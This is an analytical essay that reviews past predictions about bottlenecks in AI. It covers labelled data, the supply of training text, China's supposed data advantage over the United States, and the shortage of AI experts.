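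Some of this gain came from compute. Sun and colleagues made four passes over every subset, so the network trained on 300 million images took thirty times as many steps as the one trained on 10 million. On the full 300 million images, tripling the number of steps raised the COCO score from 35.0 to 36.8. The larger dataset's advantage over ImageNet also grew with network size, from 1.87 points for a 50-layer network to 3 points for a 152-layer one. An earlier study using smaller networks had found that performance levelled off at 100 million images.

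The experiment supported the view that vision researchers needed more data, but it weakened the case that people had to label it. Cheap, unreliable labels worked well in large enough numbers. Using more detailed labels made little difference. With 30 million images in each case, a network trained on about 1,000 categories scored 31.2 and one trained on 18,000 scored 31.9. Sun and colleagues thought this suggested a bright future for learning without labels, although such methods still performed far worse in 2017. In their summary for Google Research, they nevertheless called for more large, task-specific datasets. Each of their four tests also relied on a human-labelled dataset for the final stage of training.

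### How language models did without labels

Text turned out to need even less labelling than images. In self-supervised pretraining, a model learns by predicting missing parts of raw text, so the text itself supplies the correct answers. GPT-2 and GPT-3, for example, learned to predict each token from the ones before it.

1. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token of English averages about 0.8 words.
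2. The model reads a run of tokens and gives a probability to every token that could come next.
3. The training program looks up the token that really came next and computes the model's error, called the loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. It is 0 if the model was certain and right, 0.69 if it gave the token a 50% chance, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%.
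4. The program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, then repeats the process with more text.

Predicting text well requires many of the skills that people had been teaching with labels. A model that has to continue "The capital of Peru is" does better if it has stored the fact, and one that has to predict the French version of an English sentence does better if it can translate. GPT-3 could learn a task from its prompt because doing the task was often the most likely way for the text to continue.

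OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues tested it on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. It scored 55 out of 100, matching or beating three of four baseline systems without using CoQA's more than 127,000 training examples. The best specialized systems soon scored above 90. Brown and colleagues reported in 2020 that GPT-3 scored 85 with a few examples in its prompt.

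OpenAI had plenty of text for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues filtered 45 terabytes of compressed web pages down to 410 billion tokens, then added another 89 billion from books, Wikipedia and a more selective set of web pages. They trained the model on only 300 billion tokens, including less than half of the filtered crawl, because compute limited how much they could use.

The claim about labels accurately described business AI in 2016, but the prediction that labelling would hold back AI held for a narrower group and period. It failed for most language tasks within about two years of McKinsey's list, because the forecasters misjudged what could replace labels. They had some warning, since Warden's exception was well known and Sun and colleagues had pointed towards self-supervised learning. Pearce observes in *Machine Learning Eras and their Bottlenecks* that many researchers had been looking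 for ways to make do with fewer labels, but progress came from a training method that did not need them.

Labels remained important in computer vision for longer. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) still called human annotations "indispensable" in its subtitle. Language models also need some human judgement after pretraining, because predicting web text is different from being helpful. Developers pay people to write good answers and to rank the ones the model writes.

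### Chinchilla and the demand for text

Once models could learn from raw text, the amount of text became a possible limit, though in 2020 it looked like a distant one. OpenAI researchers had studied how best to use training compute. They advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Most developers of large models followed this advice and trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever the model's size.

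Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this was a mistake. They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so with fixed compute, a larger model has to be trained on fewer tokens.

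The loss is lowest when a small percentage increase in N would reduce it as much as the same percentage increase in D, which happens when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. The fitted values of α and β were nearly equal, and if they are exactly equal, D/N is (B/A)^(1/α). This formula doesn't include compute, so the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives illustrative values of 0.35 for α and 2.85 for B/A, which lead to the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

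Model size and the amount of data should therefore grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. With a thousand times the compute, a developer would need about 32 times as much text under the new rule, compared with 6 times under the old one. The earlier researchers went wrong partly because they used the same learning-rate schedule, which controls how fast a model's parameters change during training, for runs of every length. This made shorter runs perform worse than they could have.

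Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and was trained on more than four times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens). It scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, above Gopher's 60.0% and the 63.4% that forecasters had expected from the best model in mid-2023. Under the new rule, a model the size of GPT-3 should be trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as GPT-3 was. A model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens.

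*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, cites evidence that fewer tokens per parameter are optimal if the text is better. But many developers now use far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheap to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model on nearly 100 times the recommended number of tokens per parameter.

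### When the text runs out

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, has twice projected when developers will have used all the text people have made public. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) projected that high-quality text, such as books and Wikipedia, would probably run out before 2026, and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. A 2024 revision replaced these dates with a single range of 2026 to 2032 and a median of 2028.

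Villalobos and colleagues had new evidence from other researchers that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than hand-picked collections, so running out of books mattered less. They also had evidence that models could keep learning when trained on the same text several times. They estimated that the indexed web held about 510 trillion tokens (with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion). They thought 10 to 40% of this was good enough to use, and that repetition could make it worth up to five times as much. The two adjustments roughly cancel out, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

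The largest datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024. At that rate, the largest dataset would reach about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, 86 trillion in 2026, 207 trillion in 2027 and 498 trillion in 2028, when it would pass the supply. The actual model also accounted for limits on compute. If developers trained on five times the recommended tokens per parameter, they would need √5, or 2.2, times as much text, and the supply would run out about a year earlier. The date depends little on the size of the supply, because demand grows so quickly. Adding the contents of social media and messaging apps would delay it by only about a year and a half.

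Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably get past the shortage with synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient learning, and did not predict that progress would stop on that date. They also cited Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt the scaling of AI.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the creators of AlexNet, said in a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data" because there is only one internet. He also said that pretraining as people knew it would end.

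As of December 2026, these predictions have had mixed results. Leading developers stopped disclosing their datasets, so it is hard to check whether high-quality text ran out when predicted, but the feared slowdown has not happened. The revised range has only just begun, and 2028 is still a reasonable central guess for a developer that keeps increasing its datasets at the old rate. Sutskever was right about the change of direction, as Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that improvements increasingly came from techniques applied after pretraining. But they also found that more compute for pretraining was still producing better models, so his prediction that pretraining would end has not come true so far.

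### What developers buy and generate now

Developers cannot solve the problem by hiring people to write ordinary text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Developers now look for data from which models learn more per token.

A large part of the training data is synthetic, meaning that models produce it. Synthetic data works best where answers are easy to check. For example, a model can attempt many mathematics problems, a program can discard the wrong solutions, and the next model can train on the rest. When output is hard to check, repeated training on it can make models' writing more uniform and less realistic, although mixing in human text helps.

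Developers also use reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces or games in which a model attempts a task, a scoring program awards points, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A single environment can provide a huge amount of practice, but someone has to design realistic tasks and a scoring method that the model can't cheat. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several frontier developers, told Transformer for its article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that human expertise was the main constraint. For example, environments that teach models to resist malicious instructions need specialists in attacking AI systems, and there are few of them. McIntyre warned that companies would produce "slop" if they tried to expand too quickly.

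According to Transformer, AI companies' spending on outside data has risen over the past two years to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on compute. They also use some of their own compute to generate data. Some guesses put this share at about 20%, or billions of dollars for each company. These rough figures suggest that data is a large and growing cost that developers can still afford.

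The old concern about labels has partly returned with tasks that experts write and pair with a scoring method. Like a labelled example, each task defines what a correct answer is. Developers need far fewer of these tasks than photo-tagging systems needed labels in 2016, but each one takes much more skill to make. People now disagree about whether that will slow down AI that improves itself.

### Data as a company's defence

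Ng also argued in his 2016 article that data was the "defensible barrier" for many businesses, because leading teams could copy one another's software within a year or two but would find it exceedingly difficult to get another company's data. The Waiter's Pad (2018) describes the loop that Ng taught to students at Stanford, in which data improves a product, the product attracts users, and the users generate more data. A company that kept this loop going for long enough would be hard to catch.

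Others doubted this at the time. The economist Hal Varian pointed out that data is non-rival, meaning one company's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and thought "ownership" was the wrong way to think about it. *Are Datasets the New Server Rooms?* (Peng, 2016) discussed a comparison between datasets and the servers that early internet startups had to buy before they could open. The cost of servers kept out competitors without much capital until cloud computing and open-source software removed most of it.

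For general-purpose models, the doubters have mostly been right. OpenAI built GPT-3 largely from web pages that anyone could download. Startups could then rent or download a pretrained model that already had most of the capabilities they would have gained from a private dataset, roughly as cloud computing had let them rent servers instead of buying them. Rivals can also train on a leading model's answers, which gives them some of the value of its data without access to the data. Anthropic alleges that three Chinese developers did this with its models. Even the new expert-made data is not always exclusive. Trajectory Labs, for example, sells to several frontier developers.

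But Ng had written about "many businesses", and most businesses do not build general-purpose models. By 2022 he was promoting "data-centric AI" and running Landing AI, which makes software for building AI systems, especially for computer vision. Fortune (2022) lists the electronics manufacturer Foxconn and the car-parts maker Denso among its customers. Pictures of defects from one factory's production line are not on the public web, and a competitor would struggle to get them. The claim therefore held for a narrower group of companies, those with specialized records that no public source can replace. Even for them, it is unclear how long the advantage will last, because each new generation of general models needs fewer examples to learn a specialized task.

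## The prediction that China's data would give it the lead

Ng had argued that data could protect a company from its rivals. Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who had run Google's business in China, made a similar argument about countries. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* and accompanying talks and articles, Lee predicted that China would overtake the United States in AI, largely because it had more data. *Messier than Oil*, a CSET paper, quotes his line that if data was the new oil, China was "the new Saudi Arabia". Lee had a financial interest in the prediction, since his firm invested in Chinese startups and AI was its biggest field, but he explained his reasoning more fully than most forecasters did.

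### Lee's four premises

1. **Researchers have already made the main discovery.** In *The Four Waves of A.I.* (2018), an essay adapted from the book, Lee counted only one true breakthrough in 60 years of AI. This was deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He thought human-level AI would take dozens more.
2. **The contest is now about applying it.** Lee compared the period to the one in which people were finding uses for electricity. The race was over who could "implement faster and better", he told a conference, as Barrett reported in *Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race* (2018).
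3. **Applying it takes data more than brilliant researchers.** A passage from the book on the website QuoteWise ranks data above both computing power and talent. Beyond a certain threshold, Lee argued, extra talent brings diminishing returns, and an average engineer with far more data can beat the world's leading experts.
4. **China has the most data.** Lee estimated that Chinese apps had three to four times as many users as American ones and recorded three to four times as much about each, because people in China used their phones to pay, order meals and hire bicycles. Multiplying the two gives 9 to 16 times as much data, and Lee settled on ten.

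The conclusion depends on all four assumptions, and Lee acknowledged the weakest. In a talk that the Council on Foreign Relations published as *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, he said the assumption that no "deep learning 2.0" was coming "may very well be wrong". If one came, he thought the United States would probably lead, because it had ten times as many of the very best experts. China had more ordinary experts, which made it well equipped to build AI products "but not to disrupt AI".

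*How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (Pressman and Chandler, 2018) summarized Lee's book as predicting a Chinese lead within a decade, or by 2028. NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US* reported Lee's suggestion that China could pass the United States in business uses of AI in as few as two years, but "could" makes that forecast too vague to score.

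Two years later Lee was, if anything, more confident. "Data is everything to A.I.," he said in October 2020, according to McGregor's *COVID gave China an edge in A.I. battle against the U.S.* (2020). He expected the pandemic to help China because people who moved their lives online produced more data. GPT-3, introduced about five months earlier, had been trained mostly on public web pages.

### Ding's index

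Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had tested a similar argument six months before Lee's book came out. Qi Lu, Baidu's chief operating officer, had called data the "primary means of production" in AI and expected it to outweigh China's weaknesses in other areas. Ding replied in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) with an index of four drivers. He found one or more rough measures for each driver, calculated each country's share of the world total, and averaged the results.

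| Driver | Measures | China (%) | United States (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip production; funding for makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; presentations at a major conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI | Companies; two measures of investment | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Average | | 17 | 33 |

China led only in data. Ding then asked how much more heavily data would have to be weighted for the two countries to score equally. If data has weight w and each of the other drivers has weight 1, China's total is 20w + 48.5 and the American total is 5.5w + 124.6. These are equal when w is about 5.2, which Ding gave as "over four times". Data would then account for nearly two-thirds of the total weight.

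Ding called the index a first-cut estimate. It adds the drivers together, which assumes that strength in one makes up for weakness in another. Multiplying them instead, as in the Cobb-Douglas function, raises China's score from about half of the American score to 60% of it, because this method penalizes the United States for its low share of data. The index therefore couldn't show how much data mattered, but it did show how important someone had to believe data was to accept Lu's conclusion or Lee's.

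### Whether one kind of data helps with another

The number of mobile phone users was a poor measure of data, as Ding recognized. Matt Sheehan made a more careful comparison in *Much Ado About Data* (2019), published by MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank that studied China. He divided data into five dimensions.

Sheehan judged China and the United States to be tied on quantity of data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* Chinese companies had the larger home market, but American ones collected data from around the world. Facebook had 2.3 billion users, while the Chinese messaging app WeChat had 1.1 billion.

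China led in depth, meaning how much a company knows about each user. It also had better access to data from public places because it had many cameras. The United States led in quality, since its records were more accurate and more consistently stored. It also led in diversity, the variety of people and languages covered. Depth helps a company predict what a known customer will want next, but diversity matters more for a product that has to work in other countries. Sheehan wrote that a system trained on a billion Chinese faces would be excellent at recognizing another Chinese face but might struggle in Ethiopia or Norway.

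A more basic objection was that data collected for one purpose is rarely useful for another. Gregory Allen, of the Center for a New American Security, pointed out that no amount of health data helps a developer of driverless cars. *R&D Funding Will Help U.S. Retain AI Lead Over China* quotes CSET's director, Jason Matheny, as saying that data was not "a general-purpose resource". China's government can requisition companies' data, but according to *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of CSET's research, commercial data is often useless for military AI. Lee's tenfold lead was therefore only in certain consumer services, but his argument depended on it carrying over to the rest of AI.

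Other critics argued in 2020 that the lead would go to whichever country first worked out how to make AI learn from much less data, regardless of the size of its datasets. AlphaGo had needed many millions of practice games, far more than any human player. Image recognizers trained on huge collections could still mistake a dog for an ostrich after changes to the picture that no person would notice. These critics doubted that China would be first, because they thought censorship and state control discouraged radical new ideas.

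### The people who named chips

Some observers thought the debate should have been about hardware rather than data. Ding had already called hardware a potential bottleneck for China. The best chips for training neural networks were graphics processors (GPUs), and four of the top ten American chip companies specialized in them, while none of China's top ten did.

Allen visited China four times in the second half of 2018 and talked to officials, military researchers and executives. *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (Allen, 2019) reported that they saw their country as one of two AI giants but worried about its weaknesses in top talent, technical standards, software platforms and semiconductors. A Tsinghua University white paper said "No chip, no AI". The worry about chips had become urgent in 2018, when American export restrictions quickly brought the Chinese electronics manufacturer ZTE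 close to bankruptcy.

Allen expected chips to be the next focus of competition outside military uses because computing power often limited progress whether or not data was plentiful, especially in the most advanced research. Training on a very large dataset takes a lot of computing power. When real data is scarce, developers can sometimes simulate data instead, but that often takes even more. Sheehan made a similar point a few months later, writing that methods that generate their own data could make advanced chips and research talent more valuable and data less so.

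This reasoning has held up very well, but Allen's forecast for China's own chips has not. He rated the country's prospects in AI chips as strong, because a chip designed only for AI could outperform a general-purpose one even if it was made with older methods. Google had made its first AI chip with a process already widely available in China, and said the chip ran AI programs 15 to 30 times faster than the GPUs of the day. Yet seven years later Lee himself described the AI processors made in China as "not as scalable", and Chinese developers still wanted the American ones.

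### What language models did to the argument

Lee's premises started to fail when self-supervised pretraining let models learn from public text. Until then, companies with many users had also tended to have good training data, because users labelled the data every time they clicked or bought something. Such records, even of a billion takeaway orders, are very little help to a model learning to write or program.

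The new breakthrough that Lee had allowed for was arguably the transformer, which had already been published in 2017, though few readers in 2018 could have known what it would lead to. Lee later changed his mind, and in McKinsey's *Building an AI-driven company* he described self-supervised learning as the driver of a second golden era of AI investment. The United States took the lead in the new technology, as he had said it would.

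Some writers now say the United States has the data advantage. *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (Guo and Xu, 2026) argues that the country benefits from a much larger body of scientific publications and web text, most of it in English. But Chinese developers can download English web pages too, so the move to public text seems to have removed most of China's advantage without giving the United States an equally large one.

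The critics who expected AI developers to compete on learning from less data were partly right. Pretraining used far more data than earlier methods, but the pretrained models needed so few examples of a new task that large private datasets became less necessary for many of the applications Lee had in mind.

### Export controls and DeepSeek

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. Lee had ranked computing power below data and took little account of the possibility that China might be unable to buy it. He had some warning from two earlier cases that Allen listed, the restrictions on ZTE and a 2015 decision to limit chip exports to Chinese supercomputing centres. The controls did not create the American lead in language models, though, because GPT-3 had come out two years earlier.

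DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, then showed how much a developer could do with restricted hardware. In a December 2024 technical report, it said it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of Nvidia's leading chip with slower connections that complied with the original rules. The US government banned sales of the H800 to China in 2023. The training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming.

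Many people concluded that computing power mattered less than they had thought. DeepSeek's leaders disagreed. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute, and said it planned to use more. DeepSeek had made up for some of the missing chips with better engineering, but it still expected to gain from having more.

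### The gap in 2026

Guo and Xu put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and China's at 15%, but give no source. They expect the gap to widen and blame a lack of funding as well as the controls.

The gap between the models is much smaller. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they are some months behind. In Capgemini's *Open vs. closed AI models*, a 2026 interview, Lee, who now runs the Chinese developer 01.AI, estimated that Chinese companies spend less than a tenth as much on training as the top American ones and produce models that are 90 to 95% as capable, six to nine months later.

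Lee does not say how he measures capability, so the lag in months is the more useful number. His comparison also doesn't show that a tenth of the spending would be enough to lead. Following is cheaper than leading because a follower already knows which methods work and can train on answers from the leader's models. Lee also credits the Chinese companies' habit of publishing their models. He compares the companies to a study group whose members know that none of them will win a Nobel Prize alone.

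Lee's forecast has about two years left. So far it is failing at the frontier, mainly because he misjudged which input would matter most. He did not predict that China would lead in research, and he named the development that would prove him wrong, as few other forecasters of the time did.

### Where Lee was right, and what he says now

The argument fit the AI of 2018 much better. Companies that needed pictures of faces had an obvious advantage in China, which had many cameras and few restrictions on using them. Allen described the Chinese company SenseTime, which sold face recognition to police forces and businesses, as undisputedly one of the world leaders in computer vision. Payments secured by face recognition were everywhere in China when credit cards were still rare. TikTok, which Sheehan cited in 2019 as an early success abroad, learns what to show people from what they watch, much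 as Lee had described. Its later growth suggests that a Chinese company could turn user data into a world-leading product, though outside China the data came from foreign users.

Lee was also right that a country could achieve a lot without most of the world's best researchers. Allen cites a Tsinghua study that counted 977 top AI researchers in China and 5,518 in the United States. Some researchers at leading Western institutions had told Allen that Lee's theory was plausible because others quickly reproduced every breakthrough. Chinese developers' short lag behind the frontier supports their view and shows that good engineers can keep a country close to the lead, though Lee's claim was stronger than that.

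Lee now thinks Chinese companies are ahead in robotics. He told Silicon Valley executives that Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, had gone furthest in building affordable humanoid robots, according to VentureBeat's *Kai-Fu Lee's brutal assessment*. He attributed this to lower costs, better suppliers and fast turnaround. That supports his view that implementation matters, but the scarce input here is manufacturing skill, not data.

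Lee has revised the claim about data but not abandoned it. In the Capgemini interview, he said that China had the advantage in "AI 1.0", lost it when language models came to depend on high-quality English text, and is now regaining it. He said the new data will come from audio, video and machines working in the physical world, and argued that China will have more of it, partly because people there object less to being recorded. His own company records every meeting with a device made by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, for analysis by a language model.

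Guo and Xu expect the opposite, because they think the United States has better health, industrial and physical-world data, and that censorship and rivalry between Chinese agencies make China's data less reliable and harder to share. The balance of user data has also shifted. By their figures, ChatGPT had over 800 million users a week in 2025, while China's leading chatbots each had between 10 and 150 million a month. DeepSeek gets little data from people who download its models and run them on their own computers. Neither Lee nor Guo and Xu measure how much any of this data improves a model, though Lee's new forecast depends on that as much as his old one did.

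## The prediction that a shortage of experts would hold AI back

Lee thought an average engineer with enough data could beat a leading expert, but many employers then doubted they could hire even an average engineer. Gulf News' *Tech companies go for broke on AI talent*, a reprint of a New York Times article from October 2017, reported that fewer than 10,000 people in the world had the skills for serious AI research. People with only a few years' experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and shares. Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep-learning researcher, did not expect the shortage to ease soon, because "it takes many years to train a Ph.D."

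### How many experts there were

The figure of 10,000 came from Element AI, a Montreal startup that Bengio had co-founded. In December 2017 the Chinese internet company Tencent published a count of about 300,000 people, against a demand in the millions, according to Chen's *China’s AI dreams stymied by shortage of talent*. Diffbot, an American AI company, later counted over 700,000.

| Estimate | Whom it covers | Publisher |
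|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | People able to steer the direction of research | Tencent, 2017 |
| Fewer than 10,000 | People active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years | Element AI, 2017 |
| 22,064 | People with PhDs whose LinkedIn profiles list AI topics and programming skills | Element AI, 2018 |
| At most 90,000 | The same, whatever the date of the PhD | Element AI, 2018 |
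| 300,000 | About 200,000 people working in industry and 100,000 at universities | Tencent, 2017 |
| Over 700,000 | People with machine-learning skills | Diffbot |

The estimates differ mainly because they cover different people. In *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (2019), Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold pointed out that Element AI tried to count people who could contribute to cutting-edge research, while Tencent and Diffbot seemed to include people with only basic skills. Zwetsloot and his colleagues thought there was no single correct number, because the skills that matter depend on what someone wants to do with AI.

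Element AI explained its 2018 method, but accounts of it conflict. BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration* reported that the search covered people who had finished their PhDs by 2015, so that they would have some work experience. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?*, a reprint of a Bloomberg article, reported that it covered those who had finished *since* 2015. The second version fits the numbers better because dropping the date rule roughly quadrupled the count, which is plausible if it added all the older graduates but not if it added only two or three years of new ones.

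In the same report, about 14% of the 22,064 people were looking for work, which seems at odds with a desperate shortage. A stricter search, for people who listed specialized AI software, found 6,138, of whom 28% were available. Some may already have had jobs and been open to offers, but one would expect the most sought-after group to be harder to hire.

The claim of a shortage also depends on an estimate of demand, for which there was even less evidence. China Daily's *Employers put emphasis on hiring top AI talent* gave Tencent's "millions" as "more than 1 million". An article that Slashdot quoted at the time called Tencent's figures "unavoidably speculative" and noted that the study gave little detail about its methods.

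### Who wanted the numbers

Element AI sold AI services to companies that could not hire their own specialists, so it stood to gain if customers thought specialists were rare. Bloomberg raised this with Element AI's chief executive, Jean-François Gagné, who said the aim was to persuade governments and universities to train more people, and that the shortage was slowing the company's own growth. Tencent's co-author was Boss Zhipin, a recruitment website. Diffbot's count was a demonstration of its own search software, as Xconomy described in *Diffbot’s A.I. Engine Draws Global Map of Machine Learning Expertise*.

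None of this makes the numbers wrong, and Element AI was open about its later method and the biases in its data. But the figure of 10,000, which had no published method, was the one that spread. *Identifying AI talents among LinkedIn members* (Roca, 2019) noted that the European Commission's in-house think tank used it in a strategy paper in March 2018, a month after Element AI had replaced it.

The original figure was also too low by Element AI's later standard. In its next report, Element AI counted 22,400 people who had published at 21 leading conferences in 2018, 19% more than the year before, according to VentureBeat (2019). That implies about 18,800 authors in 2017, when Element AI had said there were fewer than 10,000 experts in the world.

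### The version governments adopted

In its *AI Sector Deal*, the UK government promised to work with universities and industry to "greatly improve the supply of skills", as part of a package worth up to £950 million. The deal listed Element AI, which was about to open a London research centre, among the "AI powerhouses" investing in the country. *Europe has an artificial-intelligence skills shortage* (2020), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argued that the lack of skills meant fewer European businesses could use AI. In 2019, German firms took an average of six months to fill each technology post.

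The strongest official statement came from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress. Its interim report in November 2019 made training and recruiting AI talent one of five lines of effort, as CNAS's *Artificial Intel* (2019) noted. *Technical Talent in Government*, a chapter of NSCAI's 2021 final report, describes an "alarming talent deficit" in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies and calls it the greatest impediment to the United States being "AI-ready by 2025".

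Claims that a shortage of experts would hold AI back conflated several predictions. The shortage might slow the whole field, or it might stop companies and governments from adopting AI. Or it might be limited to a few hundred top researchers, who would stay scarce however many students took machine learning courses.

### Whether the field slowed down

Few people predicted outright that AI research would slow for lack of researchers. Ian Goodfellow, a prominent machine-learning scientist who had worked at Google, came close when he called visa restrictions "one of the largest bottlenecks to our collective research productivity" (quoted in Zwetsloot et al.).

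The number of people in the field has grown a great deal since then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, an increase of about 9% a year. Sixteen major conferences drew about 101,000 attendees in 2025, a figure that includes online attendees and counts people once for each conference they attended. NeurIPS alone had about 20,500 reviewers that year, according to IntuitionLabs. That is nearly as many people as Element AI had found publishing across the 21 conferences it studied in 2018.

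Bengio's argument about the time it takes to train a PhD was sound but incomplete. The number of computer science doctoral students in the United States barely changed between 2007 and 2017, although applications soared. But companies had other ways to find researchers. Google and Facebook taught deep learning to their existing engineers, and smaller firms hired physicists and astronomers, who already knew the mathematics. The number of people describing themselves as AI professionals on LinkedIn rose by about two-thirds between Element AI's 2018 and 2019 reports, far faster than universities could have trained them. Some of that rise was relabelling, because people add fashionable skills to their profiles, as Roca warned.

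Compute grew much faster than the number of researchers. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If researchers had been the bottleneck, the extra compute would have achieved little, but the models improved enormously. The prediction that a shortage of experts would hold back the field therefore failed, and Goodfellow's visa problem was a local constraint. More researchers would still have helped, and most people AI Impacts surveyed thought that halving research effort would have substantially reduced past progress.

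Zwetsloot and colleagues also warned that American science would suffer significantly if foreign-born researchers stopped coming. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in the last year. The country still produced 59 notable models in 2025, compared with China's 35. But it is too early to judge the warning, because about half of the fall since 2017 came in the last year, probably too late to have much effect on those models. Based on those percentages, arrivals a year earlier were still at about 55% of their 2017 level.

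### Whether companies and governments could adopt AI

The fear about adoption was more common. Zwetsloot and colleagues cited economists who worried that a shortage of trained workers could slow the spread of AI and any productivity gains.

Adoption has nevertheless been fast. The AI Index found that 88% of organizations used AI in 2025 (reported in Stark Insider, 2026). Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI. Yet 35% of organizations in Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* (2025), published by the UK government, still struggled to fill AI jobs, especially senior ones.

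Both findings can be true because most companies no longer need an expert to use AI. In 2018 a company usually had to build a system for its own task or pay a firm like Element AI to do it. Now it can subscribe to a general-purpose model, and its staff can type instructions in ordinary language. *AI Engineers Commanding Six-Figure Salaries* (Feldman, 2017) suggested that the technology itself might eventually solve the shortage, and for these companies it largely did.

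The prediction held for organizations that need their own specialists, but it failed for business as a whole. Pretrained models removed much of the need for experts, much as they did for labelled data. This conclusion is somewhat uncertain, because a firm whose staff use a chatbot counts as an adopter even if it lacks the people to redesign its work around AI. A shortage of skills may still be limiting how much such firms gain.

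A field can also have too many beginners while it is short of workers overall. In 2018, Gagné forecast that new university courses would take at least three or four years to start easing the shortage. Sixth Tone later described Chinese AI graduates struggling to find jobs and competing with people who had switched from mathematics and finance. That same year, an official institute reported a shortfall of 300,000 AI workers. Employers wanted experience and published papers, which graduates could not quickly get from the courses.

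NSCAI's claim about government is harder to judge. The commission compared 430,000 open computing jobs in 2020 with 71,000 new computer science graduates a year, but this leaves out everyone who changes jobs, immigrates or learns to program without a degree. It also blamed slow hiring and security clearances, and thought the biggest obstacle to recruitment was the difficulty of doing meaningful work with modern tools in government, rather than pay. These problems would leave an agency short of specialists even if the country had plenty.

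NSCAI proposed a part-time reserve of technologists who would work for the government at least 38 days a year, and a new academy to train civil servants. The claim that a lack of talent was the *greatest* impediment is too vague to score. A count of the specialists agencies hired by 2025 would show whether the deficit had shrunk, but not whether it had mattered more than other impediments such as outdated tools.

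### The few hundred at the top

The narrowest prediction held up best. Tencent said in 2017 that fewer than 1,000 people could steer the direction of AI research, and that competition was most intense for them. Recruiters still talk about numbers of that size. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a 2026 华尔街见闻 report on the competition for AI talent in China, cites a headhunter's estimate that only about 200 people in the country could lead a large pretraining run. When ByteDance began systematically recruiting leading researchers in 2024, its list had a few hundred names.

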